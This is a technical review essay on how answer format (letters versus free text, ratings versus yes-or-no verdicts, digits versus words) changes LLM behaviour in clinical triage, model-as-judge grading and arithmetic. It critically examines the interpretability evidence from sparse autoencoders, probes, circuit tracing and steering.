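Some of that difference may come from the variants, since the six models saw only the reference version. But Ramaswamy and colleagues also quote under-triaged responses to variants with no reassuring remark and no obstacle to care. The replication shows that the 51.6% does not carry over to six other models, which were used through their developers' APIs. It did not test ChatGPT Health, which ran on a smaller GPT-5 model according to the original study's log, so it does not show that ChatGPT Health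 would have triaged these patients correctly in another format.

Requiring the model to answer with a letter may also change its advice. A model that would tell a patient to check their ketones first may choose D when it cannot ask for the reading, because D is the safer guess. Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that each format produces a separate response, so their design measures sensitivity to format but cannot show how much of the error comes from format and how much from capability. The design also cannot locate the effect inside a model, so Fraile Navarro and other coauthors recorded activations in open models on the same vignettes.

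Ramaswamy and colleagues do not appear to have replied publicly to the replications. Their argument that 51.6% is a lower bound remains untested, because the patient messages in the 60-vignette study kept all the facts, whereas real patients may leave some out.

OpenAI objected to the original study for a different reason. A spokesperson told the trade publication Medical Economics that ChatGPT Health is built for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, not for a single recommendation from a single prompt. The free-text conditions in the replication also stop after one answer, before the patient can report a glucose reading. Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose a multi-turn test in which researchers script the patient's answers and score the recommendation only after the model has had a chance to ask questions.

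## Emergency triage: where inside the model the format effect appears

The replication of the ChatGPT Health study showed that triage scores change with the answer format, but not where in the computation the change arises. Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, looked for it inside three open models: Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-8B. They compared two hypotheses:

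- *Representation shift*: asking for a letter changes how the model represents the patient's case.
- *Output mapping*: the model represents the case the same way, but the format changes how it turns that representation into an answer.

The researchers conclude that their measurements support output mapping. However, the prompts put the format instruction after the patient's message, which guaranteed part of this result.

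### Which format helps depends on the model

The researchers used the same 60 vignettes, both in the original wording and as patient messages. They tested each version with and without an *answer template*, which is 50 to 60 tokens at the end of the prompt containing an instruction to answer with one letter and a list of the four levels of care. Two language models judged the free-text answers, and an answer counted as correct only if both accepted it.

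| Model | Patient message, letter | Patient message, free text | Original wording, letter | Original wording, free text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 55.0% | 71.7% | 58.3% | 63.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 81.7% | 71.7% | 81.7% | 73.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.0% | 68.3% | 75.0% | 70.0% |

On patient messages, free text was better by 16.7 points for Gemma 4B but worse by 10.0 points for Gemma 12B and 6.7 for Qwen. The Qwen difference is not statistically significant, and neither are the differences on the original wording.

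Gemma 4B answered 14 patient messages correctly in free text but incorrectly when it had to give a letter. For 13 of them, it chose B (an appointment in the coming weeks) as its letter but recommended C (a doctor within 24–48 hours) in free text.

Gemma 4B failed all four vignettes in which the emergency room is the only correct answer, whether it answered with a letter or in free text. The original 51.6% under-triage rate comes from these vignettes. Gemma 12B got two of the four patient messages right with a letter and one in free text. The format effect in these models therefore appears mostly in less urgent decisions.

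Conditional advice explains little of the gaps. When the judges could label an answer as deferred, they agreed on only four such answers from Gemma 12B, two from Qwen and none from Gemma 4B. One of these answers was to go to the emergency room if the patient's blood pressure was above 180/120, with slower options for lower readings.

### Shuffling the answer key

In a permutation test, the researchers reran each patient message through the models with all 23 other ways of assigning the four letters to the four levels of care.

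| Model | Same letter as before | Same level of care as before | Accuracy, original key | Accuracy, shuffled keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 22.4% | 64.5% | 55.0% | 69.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 20.8% | 80.3% | 81.7% | 76.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 23.3% | 82.6% | 75.0% | 75.4% |

The models kept their letter no more often than chance, and usually kept their recommendation.

Shuffling the key brought Gemma 4B close to its free-text accuracy. The model still had to read the same messages and answer with a letter, so neither requirement alone can explain its low original score. The problem is specific to the original key, which runs from the least urgent care at A to the most urgent at D. Fraile Navarro and colleagues suggest that this key interacts with the model's preference for certain recommendations, although they don't explain how. The shuffling result is the study's best evidence for output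 mapping, but it is only behavioral.

The key cannot explain the other two gaps, because Gemma 12B and Qwen still did 4.6 and 7.1 points better with shuffled letters than in free text.

Avoidance of the letter D also cannot explain Gemma 4B's failures on emergencies. The model recommended the emergency room in only 2 of its 1,380 answers to the shuffled prompts, so it was avoiding the recommendation itself.

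### Medical features from sparse autoencoders

To look inside the models, the researchers used *sparse autoencoders* (SAEs). A model seems to represent more features than its state has dimensions. The features therefore overlap, and a single number in the state says little by itself, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) explains. An SAE rewrites the state h as a much longer list f in which most entries are zero, then tries to rebuild the state from that list:

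f = ReLU(W₁h + b₁), ĥ = W₂f + b₂.

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction ĥ and penalizes using many entries at once. Each entry is called a *feature*, and researchers interpret it by looking at the texts that activate it. The SAEs in this study use variants of ReLU that keep only strong activations. At layer 29 of Gemma 4B, the state has 2,560 numbers and the SAE has 16,384 features, of which a typical token activates 57.

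An SAE also loses information, so analyses of its features miss whatever it leaves out. The reconstruction error was about 14% for the Gemma models and 34% for Qwen.

For each layer they studied, Fraile Navarro and colleagues selected three features that respond to medical text but rarely to other text. For Gemma 12B and Qwen, the medical text was the same 60 patient messages the researchers later studied, and the other text was a set of everyday requests, such as how often to feed a puppy.

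These features detect medical content rather than urgency, and they miss some of it. In Gemma 4B, the three features were active in both formats on 30, 44 and 26 of the 60 messages, respectively. None were active on a message about symptoms of high blood pressure.

The researchers took each feature's highest activation anywhere in the prompt and compared it between formats:

difference = |a − b| / ((|a| + |b|) / 2).

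For one message, a medical feature in Gemma 4B reached 1,335 with the template and 1,348 without it, a relative difference of 0.01. A feature active in only one format would have a relative difference of 2. The medical features' average was 0.004 in Gemma 4B and 0.003 in Gemma 12B, compared with 0.28 and 0.12 for random features of similar strength. This suggests that the format doesn't change how the model represents the case's medical content.

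### Why early processing has to look unchanged

These models cannot attend to later tokens, so an answer template that comes after the patient's message cannot affect how they process the message. If a patient writes "I can't catch my breath", the model's internal state at "breath" is the same whether or not the template follows. Measurements taken only on the patient's message must therefore match across formats, apart from rounding errors and small differences in how the text splits into tokens.

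This also applies to the study's test for information about urgency. The researchers trained linear probes on SAE features to identify the 28 vignettes for which the emergency room is an acceptable answer. For 24 of these, seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours is also acceptable. The table gives each probe's *AUC*, the probability that it scores a random emergency above a random non-emergency, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

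| Model | Message, letter | Message, free text | Decision token, letter | Decision token, free text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.954 | 0.962 | 0.871 | 0.879 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.993 | 0.994 | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.525 | 0.485 |

The high scores on the message show that a classifier can extract emergency status from the activations there. The probes received practically the same activations in both formats, so the agreement between their scores is not a finding.

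Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that the design guarantees some similarity, and they ran several checks. The medical features peaked inside the patient's message in 98 to 100% of cases, whereas the random features tended to peak on the template. Within the message alone, the difference between formats fell to between 0.002 and 0.006 for both medical and random features. The contrast between the two groups held across 1,000 new random draws. In Gemma 4B, it also held when the comparison included only random features that were active on at least a quarter of the prompts.

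These checks show that the medical features respond to clinical text and that the formats differ outside it, but they can't show that the format leaves the model's representation of the case unchanged. Each template token can attend back to the patient's message, so the model may combine the clinical details differently while processing the answer options. Such a shift could be confined to these later positions, which the measurements on the message exclude.

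The result also depends on the layer. At layer 24 of Gemma 12B, the medical features changed more between formats than the random ones did. The researchers attribute this to medical words in the answer options and limit their conclusions to late layers.

### Moving the instruction to the front

If the format instruction comes first, it can influence the model's state at every word of the patient's message. Fraile Navarro and colleagues tried this order in Gemma 4B, but only for a different probe, which reads the state at the last token and predicts whether the model will switch between right and wrong when the prompt changes.

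With the instruction in its usual place, the probe predicted changes between the letter format and free text with an AUC of 0.77 to 0.78 in late layers. Moving the instruction to the front raised this by 0.02 to 0.05. For changes between the patient message and the original wording, both in the letter format, the AUC was 0.78 to 0.80 with the instruction in its usual place. Moving the instruction to the front lowered this by 0.08 to 0.13, and the result was no longer significant.

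The signal that predicts these changes therefore depends on where the instruction is placed. This result does not show whether the format affects how the model represents the case, because the researchers did not repeat the emergency probes or the medical-feature comparison with the instruction in front. Repeating them that way would have been a fairer test of the representation-shift hypothesis.

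### What happens just before the letter

At the decision token, the medical features were inactive for all 60 vignettes in all three models. The emergency probes also did worse there than on the message, although the drop was not significant for Gemma 4B. The researchers interpret this as clinical information fading while the template becomes dominant.

The weaker probe scores can't explain the format effect, because they fell by similar amounts in free text. In Qwen, the probe was at chance in both formats, yet the model still answered 75% of the patient messages correctly when it had to reply with a letter. Information about urgency must reach Qwen's answer in a form the probe missed. It may be in the one-third of the state that the SAE fails to reconstruct, or arrive after layer 31, the only layer examined closely.

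The comparison between positions is also uneven, because the probe could use each feature's highest activation across all the message tokens but only a single activation per feature at the decision token.

The researchers then estimated how much each feature contributes directly to the logit of each letter:

contribution = activation × (feature direction · letter direction).

The letter direction is that letter's vector in the unembedding matrix. Features that peak on the template accounted for 93.2% of the total absolute contribution in Gemma 4B and 91.9% in Gemma 12B. The three medical features contributed nothing because they were inactive.

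These percentages describe where the features peak, which may not be where their information comes from. In the models Wong and colleagues studied, the signal that an option is correct appeared at the line break after that option. In a triage prompt, that line break is part of the template. A feature meaning "option C fits this patient" could therefore count as a template feature even though it depends on the patient's symptoms, and a model that used the clinical details perfectly might produce the same percentages.

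The total also includes features that raise all four letters together and so don't affect which one the model chooses. In Gemma 12B, features that peak in the patient's message contributed 22.6% of the chosen letter's lead over the runner-up. In Gemma 4B, they contributed an estimated −15%, with a confidence interval that includes zero. The calculation for Gemma 12B also stops at layer 31 of 48, so it leaves out the last third of the model.

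### Descriptions from a natural-language autoencoder

The study's other source of evidence is a *natural-language autoencoder* (NLA), a method that Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. It uses two modified copies of the model under study. A *verbalizer* writes a description of an activation, and a *reconstructor* predicts the activation from that description alone. Training rewards descriptions that lead to a good reconstruction.

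Fraile Navarro and colleagues applied a released NLA to layer 32 of Gemma 12B, and two language models classified its descriptions. At the end of the patient's message, all 60 descriptions were mainly about medical content. At the decision token of the letter prompts, all 60 were mainly about the answer template and mentioned medicine only secondarily. A typical one begins "Structured quiz format with answer choices".

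NLA descriptions often contain false details. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, tested the released NLA for Gemma 3 12B and found that the source text contradicted or failed to support 83.1% of its claims. Still, a language model that saw only the descriptions correctly answered 84.7% of classification questions about the source. In an example from another model's NLA, the source gave a performer's real name. The description correctly indicated that the source gave a real name, but it invented several wrong names.

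Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that claims about broad themes are more reliable than those about specific details. The triage study relies only on broad themes, so the lower reliability of details matters less. The study's bigger problem is that it has no descriptions of the decision token in free-text prompts. Its descriptions show that the template dominates at the end of a prompt that contains one, but not how the two formats differ just before the answer.

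### Attempts to change the answer

In Gemma 4B, the researchers also removed the three features most closely aligned with the difference between formats, which changed the state by an average of 0.4% of its size. Separately, they subtracted the average difference between the formats from the state at every token, at up to four times its normal strength (6.7% of the state's size). Across these experiments, at most 2 of the 60 answers changed. Both changed from C to B on vignettes where either letter was acceptable.

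Such small changes to the state may have been too weak, so the result doesn't prove that these features are irrelevant. But it leaves the study without causal evidence for its localization. Fraile Navarro and colleagues plan to use activation patching between matched decision-token states.

### The gap between decodable information and action

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, found a related problem in a model that answered in free text instead of choosing among lettered options. They gave Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct 400 patient messages and encounter notes, of which physicians had classified 144 as hazards and 256 as harmless. A program then searched the model's answers for phrases such as "call 911" or "call your doctor".

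The program found such phrases for 65 of the 144 hazards, or 45%. But a linear probe on the model's activations separated hazards from harmless cases with an AUC of 0.982. Basu and colleagues subtract the first figure from the second and report a 53-point gap between the model's knowledge and its actions.

The AUC compares pairs of cases across all possible cutoffs, while the 45% is the share of hazards detected at a single cutoff. The probe's accuracy was 96% and the model's was 70%, a gap of 26 points.

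Scoring errors also accounted for some of the model's misses. The prompt addressed the model as an assistant to a care coordinator, so it often wrote "contact the patient's healthcare provider", which the scoring program did not recognize. A better program raised the detection rate to 73% and cut the reported gap from 53 points to 25. Basu and colleagues mention this among their limitations but keep the 53-point figure in the abstract.

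The probe's score is also weaker evidence of knowledge than it seems. It was already 0.96 at layer 0, before most of the model's processing, so the words in the message may be nearly enough to identify a hazard.

The probe may also have detected where the cases came from. One physician wrote half of them, including 132 of the 144 hazards, and the other half were real messages. A classifier that labeled every physician-written case a hazard and every real message a non-hazard would be right 80% of the time.

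Basu and colleagues then tried to correct the errors by intervening in the model. They also tested Steerling-8B, a model built to pass its computation through named medical concepts that researchers can adjust. The table shows each method's strongest reported result for steering toward hazards.

| Method | Model | Missed hazards corrected | Detected hazards lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusting medical concepts | Steerling-8B | 19 of 85 | 24 of 47 |
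| Raising hazard-related SAE features | Qwen 2.5 7B | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Adding a correction direction at layer 22 | Qwen 2.5 7B | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Adding a correction direction at layer 23 | Qwen 2.5 7B | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Adjusting concepts did more harm than good, and suppressing random concepts corrected more of the missed hazards (26 of 85). Changing the SAE features had no effect. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the change, but their SAE may also have been poor. They trained it on only about 63,000 tokens, and it used an average of 1,455 features per token, a large number for an autoencoder meant to be sparse.

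The correction directions point from the model's average state on missed hazards toward its average state on detected ones. Steering with them at normal strength corrected as many cases as it lost. Steering at ten times that strength gave the best result, raising the number of detected hazards from 65 to 80 out of 144. The researchers ran out of computing time for a random control at that strength. They also do not report how many harmless messages the stronger steering turned into false alarms, so the improvement could come partly from a general tendency to recommend urgent care.

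Basu and colleagues claim that the gap is robust to the evaluation format because it appeared in free text. But they tested only free text, so they show that the gap can occur without lettered options, but not that it stays the same across formats.

### What the two studies support together

In both studies, a simple classifier, or probe, could separate urgent from less urgent cases using activations recorded as the models read the text. A wrong triage answer is therefore poor evidence that the model's activations lack the relevant information. But the probes' success does not show that the model reached the right decision and failed to express it, because they learned from the physicians' labels and may combine clues in the text in a way the model never does.

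Neither study identifies the step that fails. In the triage study, the interventions changed too few answers to establish a cause, and in the other study they corrected too few errors.

Gemma 4B's results also suggest that "output mapping" covers two different problems. Many of its errors between B and C disappeared when the answer key changed, which suggests they came from how it used the key. But it almost never recommended the emergency room, whichever letter stood for that option, and it also missed all four clear emergencies in free text, even though a probe could detect emergency status in its activations. That failure looks more like the gap Basu and colleagues describe, and changing the answer format would not fix it.

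## Models as judges: star ratings against yes-or-no verdicts

Developers often have one language model, called a *judge*, grade the output of another. When researchers tested Gemma 3 12B as a judge, it rated the similarity of two sentences about a boy jumping into a lake 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, use this example to introduce their claim that a judge's evaluation stays stable, while the last stage, which turns it into a number or a word, is fragile.

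The two answers may not conflict. A judge that answers "Yes" only to pairs it would rate above 3 would give both. People had rated this pair at least 4, so the model may have underestimated the similarity both times. Comparing the probability of "Yes" with the rating across many pairs could test this. If both put the pairs in the same order, the formats differ only in where the cutoff lies.

### How far ratings and verdicts disagree

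In *Evaluating the Consistency of LLM Evaluators*, Lee, Hong and Thorne (2024) had five models judge texts on four scales: 1 to 5, 1 to 10, five degrees of agreement from "Strongly Disagree" to "Strongly Agree", and yes or no. They measured consistency with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Yes-or-no verdicts agreed poorly with 10-point ratings on every criterion, including helpfulness and factuality.

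| Scales compared | Llama 2 7B | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 and 1 to 10 | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| 1 to 5 and degrees of agreement | 0.05 | 0.91 |
| 1 to 10 and yes or no | 0.06 | 0.79 |

Llama's consistency breaks down between numbers and words, even when both scales have five levels.

Some of this disagreement is random, because a judge can give different verdicts on the same prompt. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small OpenAI models switched which of two answers they chose in about 14% of repetitions. Llama's repeated yes-or-no verdicts agreed with each other at an alpha of only 0.53. Making the sampling less random raised that to 0.96, but the verdicts' agreement with the 10-point ratings still reached only 0.21, so most of the mismatch has another cause.

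Newer judges are more consistent across numerical scales, at least on clear-cut tasks. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared ratings out of 5, 10 and 100 and found agreement of about 0.94 for sentence similarity, but 0.74 for the quality of open-ended answers. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) tested ten recent reasoning models on sentiment and toxicity. The judges' average ratings were typically within 0.11 points of people's on a 7-point scale, but changing the scale alone could shift a judge's average by up to 0.93 points. Neither study compared ratings with yes-or-no verdicts on the same items.

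A yes-or-no verdict also carries less information than a rating. In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) had three judges score several answers to each of 4,000 prompts. At least two answers tied for the top score on 77 to 78% of the prompts when the judges gave accept-or-reject verdicts, and on 40 to 47% when they gave scores out of 100.

A yes-or-no answer can also reflect a preference for one of the two words. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) separates a model's verdict from its word preference by phrasing the same decision in opposite ways. For the boy at the lake, a researcher could also ask whether the sentences are different. A model that judges them dissimilar should say "Yes" to this question, while one that favors the word "No" would say "No" to both. Feldhus and colleagues' similarity prompt asks only whether the sentences are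 similar.

### Tracing a circuit in each format

Feldhus and colleagues studied five open models: Qwen 2.5 7B and 14B, Llama 3.1 8B, and Gemma 3 12B and 27B. The models judged whether sentences were grammatical, whether one sentence followed from another, whether two sentences were similar, whether a chatbot's reply was helpful, and whether a Yelp review was positive. Each task had two versions, a 1-to-5 rating and a classification. The classification was yes or no, except in the inference task, where the labels were entailment, contradiction and neutral.

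Each minimal pair here consists of two items with opposite human labels, such as a similar and a dissimilar pair of sentences. Both prompts use the same template and have the same number of tokens. The comparison therefore finds components that respond to an item's content but misses those that make the model answer with a number.

The target of the patching is the *expected rating*, the average of the five ratings weighted by their probabilities:

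EV = Σ r · P(r).

In a hypothetical example, a model assigns a probability of 0.5 to a rating of 3, 0.3 to 4 and 0.2 to 5. It prints 3, but its expected rating is 3.7. The expected rating can show small changes in the model's judgment even when the printed rating stays the same.

To rank the connections between components, the researchers used *position-aware edge attribution patching*, a form of attribution patching that scores the same connection separately at each token position. Judging similarity requires moving information from one sentence to the other, and a method that ignored positions would blur those movements together. Within one position, the score is

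score = m · (S_clean − S_corrupted) · ∇R,

where S is the sending component's output and ∇R is the slope of the expected rating with respect to the receiving component's input. For connections between positions, the score also includes the attention weight.

The factor m is +1 for the half of the pairs in which the clean item has the higher expected rating, and −1 for the half in which it has the lower one. Without m, a connection that contributes 0.4 in one pair and −0.4 in a reversed pair would average to zero and drop out of the ranking.

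In 21 of the 25 combinations of model and task, restoring at most 200 connections in the corrupted run recovered nearly all of the difference in expected rating. The exceptions were Gemma 3 12B on chatbot replies and reviews, where recovery stayed near zero, and Llama on inference and reviews. For Gemma 3 27B on chatbot replies, restoring only five connections was enough. Restoring random connections recovered almost nothing.

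Restoring a connection close to the output can bring back a judgment that the model made elsewhere, so these results do not mean that five connections compute the rating.

### What an intersection can establish

The researchers then traced a second circuit for the classification version of each task. They call the overlap the *Latent Evaluator*, and what remains of each circuit its *Task Formatter*:

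shared part = rating circuit ∩ classification circuit.

Any two circuits that partly overlap will have a shared part and two remainders, whether or not the model separates judging from formatting. This happens even within a single format. Feldhus and colleagues split the grammar items for Gemma 3 12B into halves and traced a rating circuit from each. The two circuits' connections had a Jaccard overlap of 0.35, so if the circuits are equally large, about half the connections in each are absent from the other. Subtracting the shared part would classify those connections as specific to one half of the data.

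Only some of the researchers' checks bear on this problem. They report that the shared part found with the top 50 connections always lies inside the one found with the top 1,000, but this must be true because each circuit's top 50 connections are among its top 1,000. A second attribution method found a shared part with an average component overlap of 0.54 with the original one, and the rating circuits also held up under modest rewording of the prompts. These two results make it less likely that the shared part is an accident of one method or prompt, but they do not show that it carries a judgment.

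In the final layers, the rating circuit for sentence similarity overlapped more with the rating circuits for other tasks than with the yes-or-no circuit for the same sentences. Arbitrary differences between circuits would not produce this pattern, so the late layers probably contain some format-specific connections.

The order of the components fits less well with the proposed two stages, a shared evaluation followed by separate formatting. In Gemma 3 12B's grammar circuits, the three shared attention heads are in the last three layers, and all nine rating-specific heads come before them, some as early as layer 6. The two stages should produce roughly the opposite order, although the shared part also includes earlier MLP blocks.

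### Removing the shared part

To test whether the shared part is specific to judging, the researchers set the outputs of its components to zero and gave the models knowledge tests. As a control, they did the same to three random sets of components with the same numbers of heads and MLP blocks. The table shows accuracy on multiple-choice questions about medicine and on completing simple facts without seeing candidate answers.

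| Model | Medicine: intact | Shared part removed | Random parts removed | Facts: intact | Shared part removed | Random parts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 78% | 48% | 20% | 45% | 5% | 3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76% | 47% | 22% | 63% | 6% | 12% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 79% | 18% | 56% | 60% | 50% | 63% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 88% | 85% | 63% | 62% | 54% | 54% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 79% | 82% | 80% | 59% | 46% | 62% |

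Feldhus and colleagues conclude that the shared part is a specialized judging system in every model except Gemma 3 12B, because removing it usually damages knowledge less than removing random parts does. But the damage can still be severe, and Qwen 2.5 7B lost almost all its ability to complete facts when the shared part was removed. The random parts match the shared part in the number and type of components but not in their layers, and which ones are removed seems to matter a great deal. In Qwen 2.5 14B, the medical scores after random removal had a standard deviation of 31 points.

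The evidence that judgment collapses comes from a different intervention, in which the researchers replaced the activations of the shared connections with values from the corrupted prompt instead of setting them to zero. The corrupted item has the opposite label, so these values push the model toward the opposite judgment. The two experiments therefore don't show that a single intervention destroys judgment while sparing knowledge.

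The shared part may have a more general function than judging. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the circuit the researchers traced for yes-or-no questions that require factual reasoning contained 82 to 90% of the shared part, compared with about 5% expected by chance. They suggest that such questions also involve evaluation, but the shared components could instead help the model read and answer questions in general.

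### Moving a judgment from one format to the other

The main causal evidence is a transfer test. The researchers run a rating prompt for an item whose expected rating is above 4 and save the activations of the shared part. They then run a classification prompt for an item that the model rejects, replacing the shared part's activations with the saved ones. If the shared part carries a judgment that both formats use, the answer should flip from "No" to "Yes", or to "Entailment" in the inference task.

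| Model | Similarity | Inference | Chatbot replies | Reviews | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 100% | 99.1% | 100% | 66.4% | 100%* |
| Llama 3.1 8B | not reported | 4.2% | 22.2%* | 0% | 25.0%* |
| Gemma 3 12B | 50.0% | 3.7% | 7.7%* | 0% | 14.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 5.1% | 4.0% | 41.2% | 31.2% | 91.7%* |
| Gemma 3 27B | 96.8% | 0.7% | 5.3%* | 1.1% | 0% |

\* 26 pairs or fewer

In Qwen 2.5 7B, the transfer worked almost every time on all tasks except reviews. In Gemma 3 27B, it flipped 96.8% of the similarity verdicts but only 0.7% of the inference verdicts. Of the 24 results in the table, 11 are below 10%.

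Even if transferring the saved activations flips the answer, this does not prove that they carried a judgment. The two prompts contain different items, so the activations may carry the content of the better item, such as what its two sentences describe, and later layers could compute "Yes" from that content. Transferring activations from an equal number of randomly chosen components would show how much of the effect depends on the shared part, but Feldhus and colleagues describe no such control.

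The test also leaves out the cases that prompted it, because it starts from items the model rates above 4 and ends at items the model rejects. The boy at the lake, rated 3, would probably not qualify as a source.

### Two explanations for the failed transfers

Feldhus and colleagues attribute the failure to the output stage. They argue that the shared part delivers the judgment in every model but some formatters do not accept it, and that competing labels make this worse. Using vocabulary projection, they found that the late components of Gemma 3 27B supported all three inference labels, the strongest only about 2.7 times as much as the weakest. For similarity, the ratio was about 19. An injected inference judgment would therefore be split among several labels, and no label would dominate.

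If part of the injected judgment had gone to "Entailment", that label should have become more likely, but in Gemma 3 27B its average probability was 8.0% both before and after the transfer. The number of labels doesn't predict the other results well either. Qwen 2.5 7B nearly always flipped with three labels, while with only two, Qwen 2.5 14B rarely flipped on similarity and Gemma 3 27B never flipped on grammar.

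The other explanation is that the shared components represent the judgment differently in the two formats. The researchers acknowledge this possibility but reject it, partly because of a steering experiment. They computed the average difference in the shared components' activations between good and bad items, then added twice this difference while the model processed a new prompt. Adding a difference computed from grammar ratings raised similarity ratings, which suggests that the judgment is not tied to one task.

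But this worked only between rating tasks. The table shows the average expected rating for sentence similarity before steering and after steering with directions from two sources.

| Model | Before steering | Direction from another rating task | Direction from yes-or-no similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2.86 | 4.95 | 2.08 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.04 | 4.97 | 3.47 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 3.40 | 4.72 | 2.74 |
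| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.94 | 4.98 | 3.01 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.71 | 4.66 | 3.70 |

Feldhus and colleagues present the last column as further evidence for a separate formatter. But the formatter is the same in both steered columns, because the model produces a similarity rating each time. Steering with a direction from grammar or inference ratings affects that rating, while steering with one from yes-or-no answers about similarity mostly has little effect or the reverse effect. A selective rating formatter would have to block the judgment on the same task it is rating. It is simpler to suppose that the shared components encode the judgment differently in the two formats. The researchers attribute this failure in Gemma 3 12B to a missing steerable direction.

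Transferring whole activation patterns in the reverse direction, from a positive classification prompt to a rating prompt, also had little effect. In 22 of 24 combinations, fewer than 7% of ratings rose to 4 or 5. The researchers had predicted this because a rating prompt has five competing answers. But spreading the judgment evenly over the five ratings would have moved the expected rating to 3, and it rose only from 1.59 to 1.78 in Qwen 2.5 7B on similarity and moved by at most 0.02 on any task in Gemma 3 27B.

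The second explanation fits most of the failures better, but it isn't established. The researchers report steering between formats only for similarity, and an average direction may miss a judgment that the full activation pattern contains. A transfer between two yes-or-no prompts would help decide between the explanations. If the shared part from an accepted item flipped the verdict when it came from another yes-or-no prompt but not when it came from a rating prompt, the judgment would have to be encoded in a format-specific way. If it didn't flip the verdict even within the same format, the shared part would contain too little of the judgment to determine the verdict.

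### Reading the judgment from activations

A developer could try to avoid the formatting problem by reading the judgment from inside the model. Feldhus and colleagues compared four such signals with human labels for similarity, reviews and chatbot replies:

- the rating the model prints
- the expected rating
- a linear probe trained on human labels
- the position of one attention head's activation along a single direction

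They trained this direction so that copying its value from one run into another reproduced the first run's rating. Training used only the model's own ratings as targets, so it needed no human labels.

The single direction, which gives one number from one head, followed human preferences on chatbot replies more closely than the printed rating did in four of the five models. In Llama 3.1 8B, its rank correlation with human similarity ratings was 0.82, against 0.71 for the printed rating. But the expected rating did better than the single direction in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and task, and both exceptions were in Llama. Computing the expected rating requires only the probabilities of the five rating tokens, so a developer usually gains nothing by reading the activations instead.

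The researchers also say the judgment can be read out regardless of the requested format, but all four signals come from rating prompts. To test the claim, they would need to read the same direction while the model answers yes or no and check whether it still follows the human ratings.

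## Arithmetic: sums in digits against sums in words

Many language models solve sums written in digits but fail the same sums written in words. Most of the evidence suggests that they fail while still working out the answer. This is an earlier stage than in the triage study, where Gemma 4B's trouble with its answer key seemed to arise when it turned a recommendation into a letter.

In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave 13 base models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters the same 2,000 additions and subtractions in four formats. Each problem had two or three numbers, each with two or three digits, and half the problems required carrying. Each prompt began with one solved example in the same format.

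| Format | Problem | Median accuracy | Overlap with the digit circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 44 + 22 = | 87.4% | – |
| English | forty-four plus twenty-two equals | 36.4% | 0.145 |
| Spanish | cuarenta y cuatro más veintidós es igual a | 17.9% | 0.078 |
| Italian | quarantaquattro più ventidue fa | 6.8% | 0.069 |

De Varda and colleagues used attribution patching to find which individual MLP units contribute to the answers, looking only at the decision token. The contrasting prompt was the same problem with its signs flipped (44 − 22). They averaged each unit's score over the problems in a format and took the top 1% of units as that format's circuit.

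The last column gives the average Jaccard overlap. The English and digit circuits have an overlap of 0.145, which means they share about a quarter of their units. The Spanish and Italian circuits share about one unit in seven or eight with the digit circuit. Two random sets of this size would have an overlap of 0.005. Across the 13 models, those with more overlap tended to be more accurate in English (a correlation of 0.75) and Spanish (0.58). The correlation of 0.47 in Italian was not significant.

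Some of the low overlap may come from how the model writes its answer rather than how it adds. At the decision token, the model also prepares the first token of its answer. If it answers in words, as the solved example encourages, it needs units that favor "sixty" over "66". Averages may also be noisier in a format where the model gives many different wrong answers. Results that compare problems within one format are therefore more informative.

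### Scoring toward the correct answer or the model's own

In attribution patching, researchers usually score the model's preference for the correct answer, which for 44 + 22 would be

log P(66) − log P(22),

where 22 is the correct answer to the flipped problem. This finds the parts that favor the correct answer, even when the model writes something else. De Varda and colleagues instead used the two answers the model actually gives, to find the parts behind its actual behavior.

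In an invented example, a model completes "forty-four plus twenty-two equals" with "sixty-four" and "forty-four minus twenty-two equals" with "twenty". If we treat each answer as one token for simplicity, the model's own-answer score is log P(sixty-four) − log P(twenty). Three units are more active for the plus problem than for the minus problem.

| What the unit does | Effect on the answers | Score toward the correct answer | Score toward the model's own answer |
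|---|---|---|---|
| A adds the ones digits | raises "sixty-six" by 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B copies the ones digit of 44 | raises "sixty-four" by 3 | 0 | 3 |
| C adds the tens digits | raises both by 2 | 2 | 2 |

The model writes "sixty-four" because that answer gains 5 and "sixty-six" gains only 3. Attribution toward the correct answer finds A and C and gives no weight to B, the unit that caused the error. A researcher might conclude from this that the model did the sum properly and a later step went wrong. Attribution toward the model's own answer finds B and C, which suggests the model used a faulty shortcut. If the model had answered both versions correctly, the two methods would have used the same score and found the same units.

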